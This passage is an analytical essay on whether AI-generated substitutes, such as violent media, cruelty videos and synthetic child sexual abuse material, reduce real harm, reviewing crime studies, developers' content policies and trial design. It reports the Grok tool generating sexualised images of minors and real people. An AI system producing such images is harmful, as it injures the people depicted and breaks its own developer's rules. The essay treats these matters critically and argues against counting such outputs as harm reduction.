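The table shows what researchers should see if each claim is true. Neutral content here means something equally absorbing that doesn't depict the act.

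| Claim about the content | What should happen if it is true |
|---|---|
| It occupies time | Offending falls during use and perhaps for the rest of the evening, and neutral content works just as well |
| It relieves a desire | Offending is lower after use than after neutral content |
| It strengthens a desire | Offending is higher after use than after neutral content, or users look for more extreme material |
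| It makes the act seem normal | Attitudes shift slowly, including among people with no earlier interest, and the shift outlasts the viewing |

Whether a violent film reduces or increases violence can depend on what its viewers would otherwise have done. In an invented example, 10,000 young men commit ten assaults after an evening in bars, four after watching a comedy and five after watching a violent film. The film prevents five assaults if the men would otherwise have gone to bars, but it causes one if they would have watched the comedy. Laboratory experiments make only the second kind of comparison, and they generally find more aggression right after violent clips. They also measure aggression, not crime. To learn what happens outside the laboratory, economists study events that suddenly change what millions of people watch.

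### Violent films and same-day assaults

Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, compared US cinema audiences with police records of assaults from 1995 to 2004. They took violence scores from a film-rating website, which put *Hannibal* among the strongly violent films and *Spider-Man* among the mildly violent ones. The weekend audience for strongly violent films ranged from almost nobody to 12 million people, depending partly on whether a popular one had just opened.

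Rain can send people to the cinema and keep them off the streets on the same evening, which would make films appear to prevent crime. Dahl and DellaVigna therefore adjusted for weather, season, holidays and major television events. They also replaced each day's actual audience with a prediction based on how many people saw the same films the following weekend. This prediction reflects the films' popularity, which carries over between weekends, rather than the weather on a particular day.

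The table gives the estimated change in assaults for each million people who watched a given type of film.

| Type of film | 6 pm to midnight | Midnight to 6 am |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | −0.6% | −0.6% |
| Mildly violent | −1.1% | −2.1% |
| Strongly violent | −1.3% | −1.9% |

The figures for nonviolent films are too small to distinguish from zero. In total, violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

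The evening fall in assaults is easy to explain, because people sitting in a cinema can't start fights elsewhere. By midnight the audience has left, and alcohol explains the fall after that better than relief from watching the film does. American cinemas rarely serve alcohol, so people who spend the evening there are likely to drink less. The reduction was about 1.5 times as large for assaults involving alcohol or drugs as for other assaults. It was also two to three times as large among offenders aged 21 to 24, who can drink legally, as among those aged 17 to 20.

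Dahl and DellaVigna could also look for relief more directly. Strongly violent films attract more young men, who commit more assaults than other people, so keeping this audience busy should prevent more crime. To measure the difference, the researchers used ratings on the film website IMDb. Young men gave 45.9 per cent of the ratings for nonviolent films and 54.6 per cent of those for strongly violent ones. The gap in young men's share between strongly violent and nonviolent films was 1.718 times the gap between mildly violent and nonviolent films. If the films differed only in who watched them, a million viewers of strongly violent films should change assaults after midnight by:

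−0.60 + 1.718 × (−2.05 + 0.60) = −3.09 per cent

Assaults actually fell by 1.92 per cent, so strongly violent films prevented fewer than expected from their audience. If screen violence relieved an urge to fight, they should have prevented more. Dahl and DellaVigna interpret the gap as an effect of arousal, which fits the laboratory experiments, and estimate that it offset about a third of the benefit from keeping people occupied. They call this evidence suggestive. A gap that large would appear by chance about 8 per cent of the time, and it may instead arise because some men see milder films with a girlfriend and the most violent ones with drinking companions.

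Assaults did not rebound on the following Monday and Tuesday, and there was no detectable effect one, two or three weeks later, so viewers had not simply postponed their fights by a few days. But the study could not detect a slow change in what people regard as normal. It compared one weekend with another, and someone whose attitudes had shifted over years of watching violent films would be part of the population on every weekend.

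Dahl and DellaVigna provide good evidence that violent films reduce assaults in the short run, but poor evidence that substitute content reduces harm. Assaults fell because of where the audience spent the evening, and they expect late-night basketball to have the same effect. A person who generates videos at home is not in a supervised, alcohol-free cinema. If the potential victim lives in the same home, generating videos may not even keep the two apart.

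### Violent games and televised fights

A game can occupy its players for months, which gives researchers a longer period to study. *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime* (Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward, 2016) compared sales of the top 30 games with violent crime in the United States from 2005 to 2011. It found no sign that games increased crime and perhaps a decrease, though probably a small one. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Study Finds Violent Games Reduce Violence* (2013), apparently citing an earlier draft, gives an elasticity of about −0.03, meaning that a 10 per cent rise in sales of violent games would go with about 0.3 per cent fewer violent crimes.

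*Violent Video Games and Crime* (Impink, Kielty and colleagues, 2020) covers almost the same years and reaches the opposite conclusion. In the weeks after a best-selling game rated unsuitable for under-17s came out, crime rose by 8 per cent among young people and 2 per cent among adults. Best-selling nonviolent games made no difference. There was no increase in counties that ban alcohol sales, so Impink and colleagues think violent games increase crime only when combined with drinking.

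These results are hard to reconcile. Cunningham and colleagues tracked game sales and violent crime, while Impink and colleagues tracked release dates and all crime, but that difference doesn't obviously explain why the effects have opposite signs. An 8 per cent rise in all youth crime is a lot to attribute to a game that only some young people play. Counties that ban alcohol also tend to differ from the rest of the country in other ways, so alcohol may not explain the difference there.

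Suziedelyte (2021), in *Is it only a game?*, studied individual boys instead of crime totals. Boys aged 8 to 18 answered a US family survey on different dates, so some happened to answer a few months after a popular violent game came out and others did not. Four to five months after a release, boys played for 15 to 20 minutes more on weekdays, an increase of more than 30 per cent. They did not report more violence against other people, but in some groups their parents reported that they destroyed more things.

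Suziedelyte suggests that playing makes some boys more aggressive but also keeps them out of situations where they would fight. The boys did spend less time away from home after a popular release. Dahl and DellaVigna found a similar pattern for films, where the content itself slightly increased violence but the change in how people spent their time reduced it. But the boys played only an extra quarter of an hour a day and may not have admitted to fighting, so Suziedelyte's study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

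Lindo, Swensen and Waddell (2022), in *Effects of violent media content*, found that exposure to a television show about the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), a mixed martial arts competition, reduced crime, especially assault. The reduction began in the month the show premiered in 2005 and lasted for many years. The quick start suggests that the show reduced crime by occupying people's time, and the effect may have lasted only because they kept watching. Still, if watching fights had gradually made assault seem much more normal, the reduction should have faded, which it apparently did not.

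Lindo told PsyPost (2022) that each study's effect is specific to the people who watched because of the circumstances it examined. The results also concern content that most viewers enjoy for its own sake. UFC fighters agree to fight under rules, and few people go to the cinema as a substitute for attacking someone. None of these studies tests whether an imitation satisfies a person who wants the real act.

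### Pornography and recorded sexual offences

Pornography is a closer test because it could act on the same desire that drives some sexual offences, but the evidence is weaker. Pornography has no equivalent of a film's opening weekend, when viewing rises sharply, so researchers have mostly relied on changes in law or technology that altered many other things at the same time.

Communist Czechoslovakia banned pornography until late 1989, when the ban collapsed. For nearly two decades afterward, possessing child sexual abuse material was legal. In what is now the Czech Republic, reported child sexual abuse fell sharply right after the ban ended, climbed to peaks in 1995 and 1998, and then fell again. Reported rapes rose briefly before returning to their earlier range of roughly 500 to 750 a year. Robbery and non-sexual murder increased over the same period, so a general decline in crime can't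 explain the pattern.

Researchers who compared the Czech records concluded that pornography replaces sexual offending. They opposed the use of real children but suggested that artificially produced material might serve the same purpose. The Czech figures are therefore the closest thing to population-level support for allowing such material to be generated.

That support is weak. Reported child abuse had been falling since the early 1970s, long before anyone could buy pornography legally. The revolution also changed the police, the courts and people's willingness to report crimes, and there was no similar country that kept its ban for comparison. The researchers attributed the rise in the 1990s partly to a crackdown on child prostitution and to false accusations in family disputes, but changes in policing and reporting can also lower the figures. Ó Ciardha and colleagues caution that such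 population studies are hard to interpret because they are natural experiments rather than controlled ones.

Norway offers a better comparison, because some places got fast internet before others for reasons that probably had little to do with crime. A public programme with limited funding extended broadband between 2000 and 2008. Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2013), in *Broadband Internet*, used the programme's timing to estimate the effect of internet use and found a substantial increase in reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes.

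They considered three ways this could happen. The internet might encourage victims to report offences, help offenders meet potential victims, or make people more inclined to offend. They found no sign in their data on reporting, investigations and convictions that better reporting explained the increase. They concluded that the internet had probably made some people more inclined to offend, possibly because they watched more pornography. The role of pornography is uncertain because the programme gave people access to the whole internet.

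A similar study in Germany, *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder* (Nolte, 2017), found that broadband reduced recorded child sexual abuse and had no detectable effect on rape. In Norway, as Nolte notes, rape increased in response to broadband, but child abuse did not. German broadband ran over telephone lines laid out in the 1960s, and households more than 4,200 metres from the relevant equipment could not get it without expensive work. Nolte used that limit to compare municipalities in four western states.

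Nolte also tried to find out why child abuse fell. Other crimes did not fall, which suggests that broadband did not reduce abuse simply by keeping people at home. In two of the states, recorded offences involving illegal pornography increased with broadband in 2007 and 2008, and in Lower Saxony, one of the two, more than 90 per cent of these cases concerned children. Nolte therefore thinks that some people viewed illegal material instead of abusing a child. *The internet effects on sex crime offenses* (Diegmann, 2019), the version published under the economist's new surname, keeps this interpretation. It reports a substitution effect on sex crime that neither reporting nor easier contact between offenders and victims explains.

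The German estimate seems too large to be reliable, even if its direction is right. The 2017 version estimates that each percentage point of broadband coverage prevented 0.059 cases of child abuse per 10,000 inhabitants. Average coverage rose by 84 points, which would have prevented almost five cases per 10,000. But the rate was only 0.96 before broadband and rose slightly to 1.05, so if the estimate held everywhere, child abuse would have increased about sixfold without broadband. Strictly, the estimate applies only to municipalities whose coverage depended on the distance limit, but the effect is still very large relative to the starting rate.

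Even if the direction of this result is right, it does not make the case for synthetic content, because the illegal material was probably mostly recordings of real abuse. Its viewers harmed the children in those recordings, who may have lived in other countries and do not appear in German crime figures.

### Why the population studies disagree

The Czech and Norwegian results can both be accurate because they concern different changes. The Czech records cover the end of censorship, when magazines were the main new product and few households had internet access. Norwegian broadband brought far more pornography, but also chat rooms, dating sites and other new ways to contact strangers. If those contacts caused the additional rapes, the Norwegian result would be weak evidence about the effects of pornography.

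The two countries' figures also measure different things. The Czech comparison follows national totals over time, so they also reflect everything else that changed in the country. The Norwegian one compares places that got broadband at different times, which removes the effect of nationwide changes but can't show which parts of the internet made a difference. The Norwegian design is clearly stronger on the narrow question of whether something caused a change in crime.

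Pornography might also relieve a desire in some users and strengthen it in others. In an invented example, 1,000 people at high risk of offending commit 100 sexual offences a year, and 100,000 people at low risk commit 50. If pornography cuts offending by 20 per cent in the first group and raises it by 40 per cent in the second, it prevents 20 offences and causes 20, so the total stays at 150. Pornography would reduce the total if high-risk people made up a larger share of the population, and increase it if they made up a smaller share. A national crime figure therefore can't show whether pornography has no effect or has opposite effects that cancel out.

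### The case for a victimless outlet

In 2018, before image generators could produce realistic pictures on demand, the philosophers Moen and Sterri considered whether material made without real children could prevent abuse. As Ó Ciardha and colleagues summarise the argument, making and using such material may not be harmful in itself if no real child is involved, and an outlet that involves no contact with a child might prevent real offences in some cases.

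The argument is uncomfortable, but it is also about protecting children. The strongest reason to ban recordings of abuse is the harm to the children in them, and that reason does not apply to a picture that involves no real child. If the picture keeps some users from abusing a child, banning it would lead to abuse that it would have prevented. Someone can find the material repugnant and still accept this reasoning. The argument requires only that the material prevent more abuse than it causes, not that every user benefit.

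The claim that fictional or synthetic material harms nobody when it is made and the claim that it prevents abuse need separate support. Material could have no victim in its making and still make its users more dangerous, so a philosophical argument for the first claim doesn't establish the second. The second is a factual claim that the material relieves users' desire, and it would fail if the material strengthened that desire or made users less reluctant to act on it.

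Ó Ciardha and colleagues first reply that much AI CSAM involves real children. This doesn't refute Moen and Sterri, whose argument is only about material with no real child in it, but it does mean that their argument doesn't defend AI CSAM in general.

A second objection is the lack of supervision, which also weakens the comparison with methadone. If anyone could access an outlet meant for adults with a longstanding sexual interest in children, other people would use it too. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that some adolescents already use AI tools to make sexual images of classmates. The earlier philosophical debate was mostly about adult users and didn't have to consider children who could use the outlet to harm other children.

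### Escalation and weakened restraint

The remaining objection is that AI CSAM could lead its users towards worse offences. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe two routes. Some people who use pornography compulsively may grow used to it and look for more extreme material, so a tool that produces whatever they ask for could take them from legal adult content to illegal content. Others already have a sexual interest in children but hold back because of their moral beliefs or fear of the law, and an apparently safe substitute could weaken that restraint.

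The danger to people who hold back is the more serious problem for the outlet argument, because the outlet is meant to help them. If someone has never offended and is coping without the material, there is no offence for it to replace, so it can only leave things as they are or make them worse. Someone close to offending has more to gain from relief, but a stronger desire may also be most dangerous in that person. Whoever supplies the material would have to tell these users apart.

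Ó Ciardha and colleagues use a model of sexual offending by the psychologist Michael Seto, which separates the motives for an offence from the things that make it easier to commit, such as poor self-control, alcohol, access to a victim and a lack of supervision. The model helps explain how an outlet could bring relief but still fail to prevent abuse. A user might feel less desire for a few hours but, over months, come to see abuse as less serious and so become less likely to resist the next temptation.

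Confusion about the law may also weaken restraint in people held back by fear of prosecution. In a 2024 UK survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 40 per cent of adults thought AI CSAM was legal or were unsure. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also worry that users will tell themselves synthetic images hurt nobody, and that online groups will encourage this belief. But they acknowledge that little direct evidence links such beliefs to a higher risk of offending.

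A 2022 study by Insoll and colleagues looked at people who used child sexual abuse material. Those who used it more often, or who had seen more extreme material, were more likely to seek direct contact with children. A substantial share of the sample feared that their use would cause their behaviour to escalate.

These findings are worrying, but everyone in the comparison already used abuse material, so it can't show how they would have behaved without it. People with the strongest sexual interest in children may both view more material and attempt contact more often, which would produce the same association even if viewing had no effect. Users' fears of escalating show that many did not experience the material as a dependable outlet, but not that they did escalate. The findings also don't show how people who used only synthetic material would behave.

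By contrast, Swiss researchers reported in 2009 that consuming child sexual abuse material was not alone a risk factor for later hands-on offences. Offenders with no earlier conviction for a hands-on offence had a favourable outlook. But convictions include only abuse that the authorities discover, and people who have been caught may behave differently from those who haven't. Like Insoll and colleagues' results, the Swiss results concern material that had already harmed real children.

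The two studies measure different things. Most users of abuse material might never commit a hands-on offence, even if the heaviest users are more likely than the rest to approach a child. A generator could therefore be unsafe despite a low average risk, if it increased use among the most dangerous minority. A higher risk among heavy users also would not prove that viewing had caused it.

### Missing benefit and demonstrated harm

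The case that AI CSAM leads its users to offend rests on plausible mechanisms, on associations among users of real abuse material and on warnings from child-protection organisations. That is enough to take the risk seriously, but not to establish that synthetic material turns its users into abusers or how often this happens. The lack of proof that such material relieves its users does not show that it makes them offend either.

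The outlet argument is weaker, though, because it depends on a benefit large enough to outweigh other harms. Some of those harms, such as the harm to identifiable children and the loss of investigators' time, do not depend on what users do next. Even firm evidence that users were no more dangerous than before would not offset these harms, so the material could count as harm reduction only if it made users less dangerous.

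Studies of films and games give little reason to expect that generated violence with no real victim will greatly increase assaults, and some reason to expect a small decrease while people are busy watching or playing. They give no good reason to think that simulated violence satisfies a wish to commit real violence. It is uncertain whether the same holds for people who seek out realistic cruelty to animals, because they may not resemble typical filmgoers or players.

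Ó Ciardha and colleagues would let researchers explore a controlled alternative to AI CSAM, which they suggest might not be sexual at all and could instead meet a need for closeness. They want such research to follow strict standards of evidence and clear legal and ethical limits. A clinical study could compare patients who received such material with similar patients who received only the usual therapy. A good result would support its use with patients whom a clinician had assessed and continued to see. It would be much weaker evidence for unsupervised use of a public image generator, since the benefit might depend on the supervision.

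## When an AI developer should count an output as harm reduction

Developers have to write rules for their models now, whether or not anyone runs such a study. They can permit an output for many reasons, such as its value as art or the user's freedom to ask for it. Calling it harm reduction is a stronger claim, because it means that less real harm happens with the output than without it. That is true only if:

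displacement > stimulated demand + laundering + lost enforcement

All four terms have to count the same thing, such as the number of animals hurt in a year. Laundering means the extra harm people do because they can pass it off as synthetic. Lost enforcement means the extra harm that continues because investigators have become slower or less accurate. In an invented example, a substitute spares 100 animals a year through displacement, but 60 more are hurt through new demand, 30 through laundering and 20 through lost enforcement. Those harms total 110, so ten more animals are hurt each year than before, even though each harm alone is smaller than the benefit.

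The inequality covers only effects on the real thing. If making the copy also hurts someone, that harm comes on top.

### Six questions, with the easiest first

Nobody has good numbers for these terms for most kinds of content. A developer can still settle many cases by asking, in this order:

1. Does making or sharing the output harm anyone?
2. Is it lawful to make and supply?
3. Who will use it?
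4. Would those people otherwise do, buy or watch the real thing?
5. Can people tell the copy from the original?
6. Can the developer reverse the decision?

A developer can answer the questions about harm and legality without data about demand. If the output injures a real person, or the law forbids supplying it, the developer can stop there. The law may be mistaken, and a developer who thinks so can argue for changing it or for a research exemption, but releasing the output publicly is not a reasonable way to make the case.

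The amount of displacement depends on who the users are and what they were doing before the copy became available. A developer usually knows much less about this than Panthera knew about the leopard-skin wearers. For example, a request for an AI-generated cruelty video doesn't show whether the user has ever watched a real one.

Some users might tell the model that they will commit the real harm unless it produces a simulated substitute. The model can't check this, and a rule that rewarded the claim would encourage everyone to make it. OpenAI (2025) used similar reasoning about political persuasion in the October version of its Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behavior. In one example, a user asks for arguments tailored to change his own vote. The model should decline to tailor them, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.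 A developer can better assess substitution claims when it writes its policy and can look at evidence about users as a group.

The AI-generated images most likely to satisfy users also make the most work for investigators, who have to tell them apart from images of real children. Detection tools can save some of that work. In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier that flags child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that in early tests with partner companies it flagged 48 per cent fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. A company that used to review 1,000 flagged images to find 200 abusive ones would now review 520. But this saving comes from flagging fewer innocent images, so investigators still have to find out which of the abusive ones show a real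 child.

A developer needs more evidence before making a decision it can't reverse. It can quickly switch off a feature that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded or an image they have shared.

### How a wide audience can cancel the gain

Suppose 10,000 people watch real recordings of some harmful act, and an AI tool offers them AI-generated substitutes. If 10 per cent switch, 1,000 fewer people watch the real recordings. But if the substitutes also reach a million people who had never watched the real recordings, and one in 1,000 of them starts to, that adds 1,000 viewers and cancels the reduction.

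The share of new viewers that would cancel the gain is:

break-even share = existing users who switch / new people reached

The table keeps the number of people who switch at 1,000 and assumes that one new viewer in 1,000 takes up the real thing. The 1,000 people who switch equal 0.1 per cent of a million new viewers, or 0.01 per cent (one in 10,000) of ten million.

| How the developer supplies the copy | New people reached | New users of the real thing | Change in real users |
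|---|---|---|---|
| To existing users only | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |
| To existing users, but some copies leak | 50,000 | 50 | −950 |
| Through a general-purpose tool | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Through a general-purpose tool with a larger audience | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | +9,000 |

Laundering and lost enforcement would make each row worse, so the general-purpose tool that breaks even here would do harm overall.

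Counting the people who switch to a substitute can also overstate how much it reduces demand. The people who switch most easily may be those who used the real thing least, as the choice experiment with horn users in Hanoi suggested. If these light users watched one real recording a month and committed viewers watched 20, a tenth of all viewers switching, all of them light users, would remove far less than a tenth of the viewing.

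In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI described systems like its own as interacting with hundreds of millions of people. But an image that a tool returns privately reaches only the person who asked for it, unless that person shares it. The size of an image's audience therefore depends partly on the tool's design. A tool that posts its images on a social network, or recommends them to other users, creates far more new viewers than one that does neither.

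Supplying only existing users is the approach most likely to reduce harm, but it is also the hardest to turn into a product because a developer has no list of those users. Panthera could find leopard-skin wearers at their religious gatherings, but a developer would probably need a clinic, a charity or a probation service to refer people. Many of those people would have good reason not to reveal themselves to a technology company.

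### Fiction, animals and exotic pets

A murder scene in a novel usually raises no problem of harm or legality. It prevents almost no real killings, so it is not harm reduction, but a developer can permit it for its value as fiction. A photorealistic video of an attack needs more care because viewers could mistake it for news footage. Developers can reduce that risk of deception by marking the video as AI-generated and limiting its realism.

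Generated videos of otters or monkeys living as house pets also harm no animal directly, but they replace almost no purchases of real animals, so any purchases they inspire add to demand. If ten million people watched such videos and one in a million bought an animal as a result, ten more animals would enter the trade. Developers therefore shouldn't count the videos as harm reduction, but this isn't enough reason to refuse every picture of a pet monkey. A children's book illustration, for example, is unlikely to lead anyone to buy one. It would make more sense for a developer to avoid promoting realistic clips that make wild animals look like easy pets.

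Generated videos of animal cruelty are harder to judge. No animal suffers when a video is generated, and a developer would have to check whether the law where it operates allows it. Some people who request these videos may watch real cruelty, while others may be curious or want to upset someone. If viewers of real cruelty switch to generated videos, that saves animals only if producers film less as a result, and photorealistic videos make it easier for those producers to claim that their real footage is generated.

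On present evidence, a developer should not count making realistic cruelty videos openly available as harm reduction. The developer can still help a film-maker or an animal charity that has a reason to depict cruelty. A supervised trial with people who already watch real cruelty could change this conclusion for that group, because nothing about how the videos are made rules out counting them as harm reduction in advance.

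### Why two kinds of output fail before anyone estimates demand

Sexualised images of identifiable people should not count as harm reduction, because the images themselves harm the people they depict. An image might still prevent something worse, such as an assault on the same person or on someone else, but the user gets the benefit and a person who never agreed to take part bears the harm. By contrast, a patient who takes methadone instead of heroin gets most of the benefit and bears most of the remaining risk. Even a developer with proof that the images prevented some assaults would be injuring one group of people to protect another, rather than helping users do something less harmful.

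The answer about harm would be different if the person shown were an adult who had knowingly agreed to the image, but a model that receives a photograph and a request usually cannot confirm consent.

AI CSAM fails on both harm and legality. Much of it involves real children, and even material that doesn't is illegal to supply in many countries. If an economist showed that such material displaced a great deal of abuse, legislators might have a reason to allow carefully controlled research, but both objections to a public generator would remain.

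### What four developers' rules allow

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all ban sexual content about minors. It was the only category that OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec prohibited in every circumstance. The ban covered fiction and barred the model from offering "alternative ways to access" such content. Anthropic bans sexualising minors "including in fictional settings or via roleplay", according to *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) by the terms tracker ConductAtlas. Anthropic also commits to reporting any AI-generated abuse material it detects to the authorities.

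The rules also restrict sexual images of real people. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 of drawing a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes. xAI, which developed Grok, now publishes its rules as SpaceXSI. The version that took effect in August 2026 bans undressing real people in images and removing watermarks from outputs (SpaceXSI, 2026). The issue has been less pressing for Anthropic, whose Claude models produced only text when it published *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025).

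The companies are less strict about violent content. OpenAI's 2025 text prohibited extreme gore except in appropriate contexts, such as art, news or history. Google bans content that facilitates violence but may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. SpaceXSI's users may not use the service for "engaging in animal cruelty". That phrase plainly covers hurting an animal, but it is unclear whether it also covers generating a video of someone else doing so.

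None of these rules relies on a substitution argument, although some of the reasons behind them are similar. In 2025 OpenAI let its models translate, summarise or correct most disallowed text that a user had supplied, but not sexual content about minors. It reasoned that the extra risk was minimal because the user already had the text and many other tools could do the same work. To make a substitution argument, OpenAI would have had to show that the output reduces harm, not just that it adds little.

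OpenAI considered allowing more erotica and gore for adults because many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" and the company wanted to respect their freedom. A developer can honestly make that argument without any evidence about whether such content displaces demand for real harm.

Google comes closest to allowing a substitution argument, because it may make exceptions where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". Reducing demand for real harm would be such a benefit if someone could show that it happened. But nothing in Google's policy suggests that the company has accepted such a claim, and the policy separately bans content made for sexual gratification.

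In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic mostly sets out factors for the model to weigh, along with a few things it should never do. In principle, a reduction in real harm could be one of those factors. But a model that sees only one conversation can't observe how many other people respond to similar outputs, so it is badly placed to estimate whether total harm will fall.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of foreseeable consequences. A fall or rise in demand for the real thing would be a foreseeable consequence if the evidence supported it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old one and found it similar in philosophy and practice.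 The highest-level principles had not changed, and in 2025 these included a commitment that nobody should ever use the models to create CSAM. The update therefore probably did not introduce a case for substitutes.

### The Grok episode

A written ban does little if the product doesn't enforce it, as xAI's experience showed. In July 2025 the company released a new version of Grok's image and video tool with a "spicy" mode that removed protections on adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. From December, journalists and regulators reported that people were persistently using the tools to make sexually suggestive images of young women and girls and sharing them on X.

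xAI's policy already banned pornographic likenesses of people and the sexualisation of children, but Grok created images of minors in minimal clothing and published them on X. On 2 January 2026 the French government called some of the content "clearly illegal" and said it might breach the EU's Digital Services Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January.

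xAI first responded by limiting who could use the feature. By 9 January, people on X needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, but anyone could still generate them free in the separate Grok app, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported. A payment record might help police to trace a user, and a price would deter some people. But an image of an undressed stranger harms that person just as much when a subscriber makes it.

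On 14 January, 12 days after the French complaint, xAI said it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block covered subscribers too. The company also deleted some of the images but could not delete copies people had already saved.

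The episode is good evidence that permissive release can quickly cause direct harm on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about the adult mode, because the worst images came months after that mode appeared, and the problem may have been due more to a feature that let anyone publicly edit a stranger's photograph. It is not reliable evidence about displacement, because nobody had measured beforehand how many of these users were making such images by other means or harassing people in other ways. Even if the images did replace some of that behavior, they still harmed the people pictured.

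Grok also had features that work against displacement. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that Grok's companion characters, which engage in erotic role-play, sent users notifications to continue sexual scenarios. Users could unlock special clothing by keeping up "streaks" of regular use. A clinic that wants patients to depend less on a drug would not reward them for returning more often. A developer with these features in its product can hardly argue that it supplies the content only to satisfy an existing need.

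### Whether open-weight models make refusal pointless

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters. Because these models can produce almost any kind of image and users can remove their filters, some people conclude that a company's refusal only hurts legitimate users, since determined users will go elsewhere.

The argument that users can get the same content elsewhere has some force when the content is lawful and producing it harms nobody. If a novelist can get a violent scene from a dozen other models, refusing to write it delays the novelist and protects no one. OpenAI's allowance for translating text that a user already has rests on similar reasoning.

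However, this argument undermines a claim of harm reduction, because a developer can't take credit for switches that would have happened anyway. The availability of other tools may also reduce the benefit of supplying another by more than it reduces the harm. In the reach example, a general-purpose tool drew 1,000 users away from the real thing and led 1,000 others to take it up. If 90 per cent of the people who switched would have used an open model instead, the company's tool displaces only 100. Casual viewers have less reason to install a model on their own computers, so perhaps only 20 per cent of the million would have seen such content without the company's tool. In that case, the tool is responsible for reaching the other 800,000, of whom 800 take up the real thing, so it adds 700 users on balance instead of breaking even.

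Those percentages are invented, but people with a strong existing interest probably do try harder to find an alternative. Effort matters even when the software is free. Downloadable image models had been available for years when users turned to Grok, which was already built into a social network and was free at first. If open models had made company rules irrelevant, Grok's release should have made little difference to how many such images appeared.

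Another supplier's existence does not justify producing content that directly harms someone. Each new sexualised image of a person, for example, can hurt that person again, whichever model produced it. A developer that refuses also avoids adding its reach, speed and apparent approval to what a user could do alone.

Refusal also lets a company intervene. Technopolis News reports that when a ChatGPT user asks for material that sexualises children, OpenAI now shows a warning, points the user to specialist support and suspends the account for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to permanent removal. Some of these users will probably move to an open model, where nothing interrupts them. Others may be uneasy about their behaviour and accept help. This approach tries to reduce harm without supplying a substitute, so it avoids the risks of laundering and new demand.

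*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 document, says "No, absolutely not" to the idea that capable open models make such rules irrelevant. That is right for rules about the outputs most likely to hurt people, but less obviously so for rules that mainly protect a company's reputation.

### What a responsible trial would need

A developer that believes synthetic content displaces demand for real harm could test this with content that is lawful to supply and harms nobody when it is made. That excludes AI CSAM and sexualised images of identifiable people. The test could use clearly synthetic cruelty scenes, shown to adults who already watch real ones, if the law allowed it and an ethics committee approved.

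The trial would need a baseline measured before anyone received the copy. CITES had no such baseline for its 1999 ivory sale. Researchers could record how often participants watched real cruelty over three months, then give a randomly chosen half access to the copy and ask the others to wait. They would then have to measure the same thing as they did for the baseline, unlike in the Shembe study's figures for acquiring skins.

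The trial should track how often participants watch real videos rather than how often they watch generated ones, although the second is easiest for a developer to measure. A participant could enjoy 100 generated videos a month and still watch as many real ones as before. The researchers should use browsing records if participants consent, because people may not answer honestly when asked. Even a drop in real viewing would not show that anyone had hurt fewer animals, so the researchers would also need evidence about how producers respond to losing viewers.

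The number of participants needed depends heavily on whether researchers are looking for displacement or stimulation. A standard approximation for comparing two groups is:

people per group = 7.84 × [p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q)] / (q − p)²

Here p and q are the shares of people in each group who change their behaviour. The constant 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

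Suppose 5 per cent of existing viewers would give up real recordings without the copy and 15 per cent would with it. The formula gives about 140 people per group to detect that difference. Researchers would need about 23,500 per group to detect whether the copy attracts newcomers, if one in 1,000 would take up real recordings anyway and two in 1,000 would after seeing the copy. That extra one in 1,000 is the rate that cancelled the gain in the reach example.

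A trial with 280 people could therefore detect the benefit, but it would take 47,000 to detect the harm that cancels it. The larger trial would also mean showing cruelty to more than 20,000 people who had never sought it out, which an ethics committee should refuse. A good result among existing viewers would justify supplying the tool only to them, and a developer that opened it to everyone would be going well beyond its evidence.

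The developer should also write down a stopping rule before the trial begins. For instance, it could end access if participants with the copy were watching 10 per cent more real recordings than the waiting group at any monthly check. Checking every month increases the chance of stopping because of a random fluctuation, but an unnecessary stop does less damage than months of extra harm. The trial should also pause if someone launders a real recording by passing it off as one of the trial's outputs. Participants who lose the copy may return to real recordings, so they would need support when the trial ends.

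A stopping rule works only if the developer can stop the trial, so the trial would have to run on the developer's own servers, with limits on downloading and sharing. A trial that releases an open-weight model can't meet this condition, because the developer couldn't withdraw the model after a bad result.

Someone outside the company should decide whether the stopping rule applies and analyse the results, since the company gains from continued use. A trial of OpenAI's warning messages is a partial precedent. Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania evaluated it independently, according to Technopolis News, but had also helped to develop the messages. That overlap may matter little for a warning, which is unlikely to do much harm if it fails. For a trial of substitute content, the evaluator should have had no part in designing the product and should have a contractual right to publish results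 the developer dislikes.
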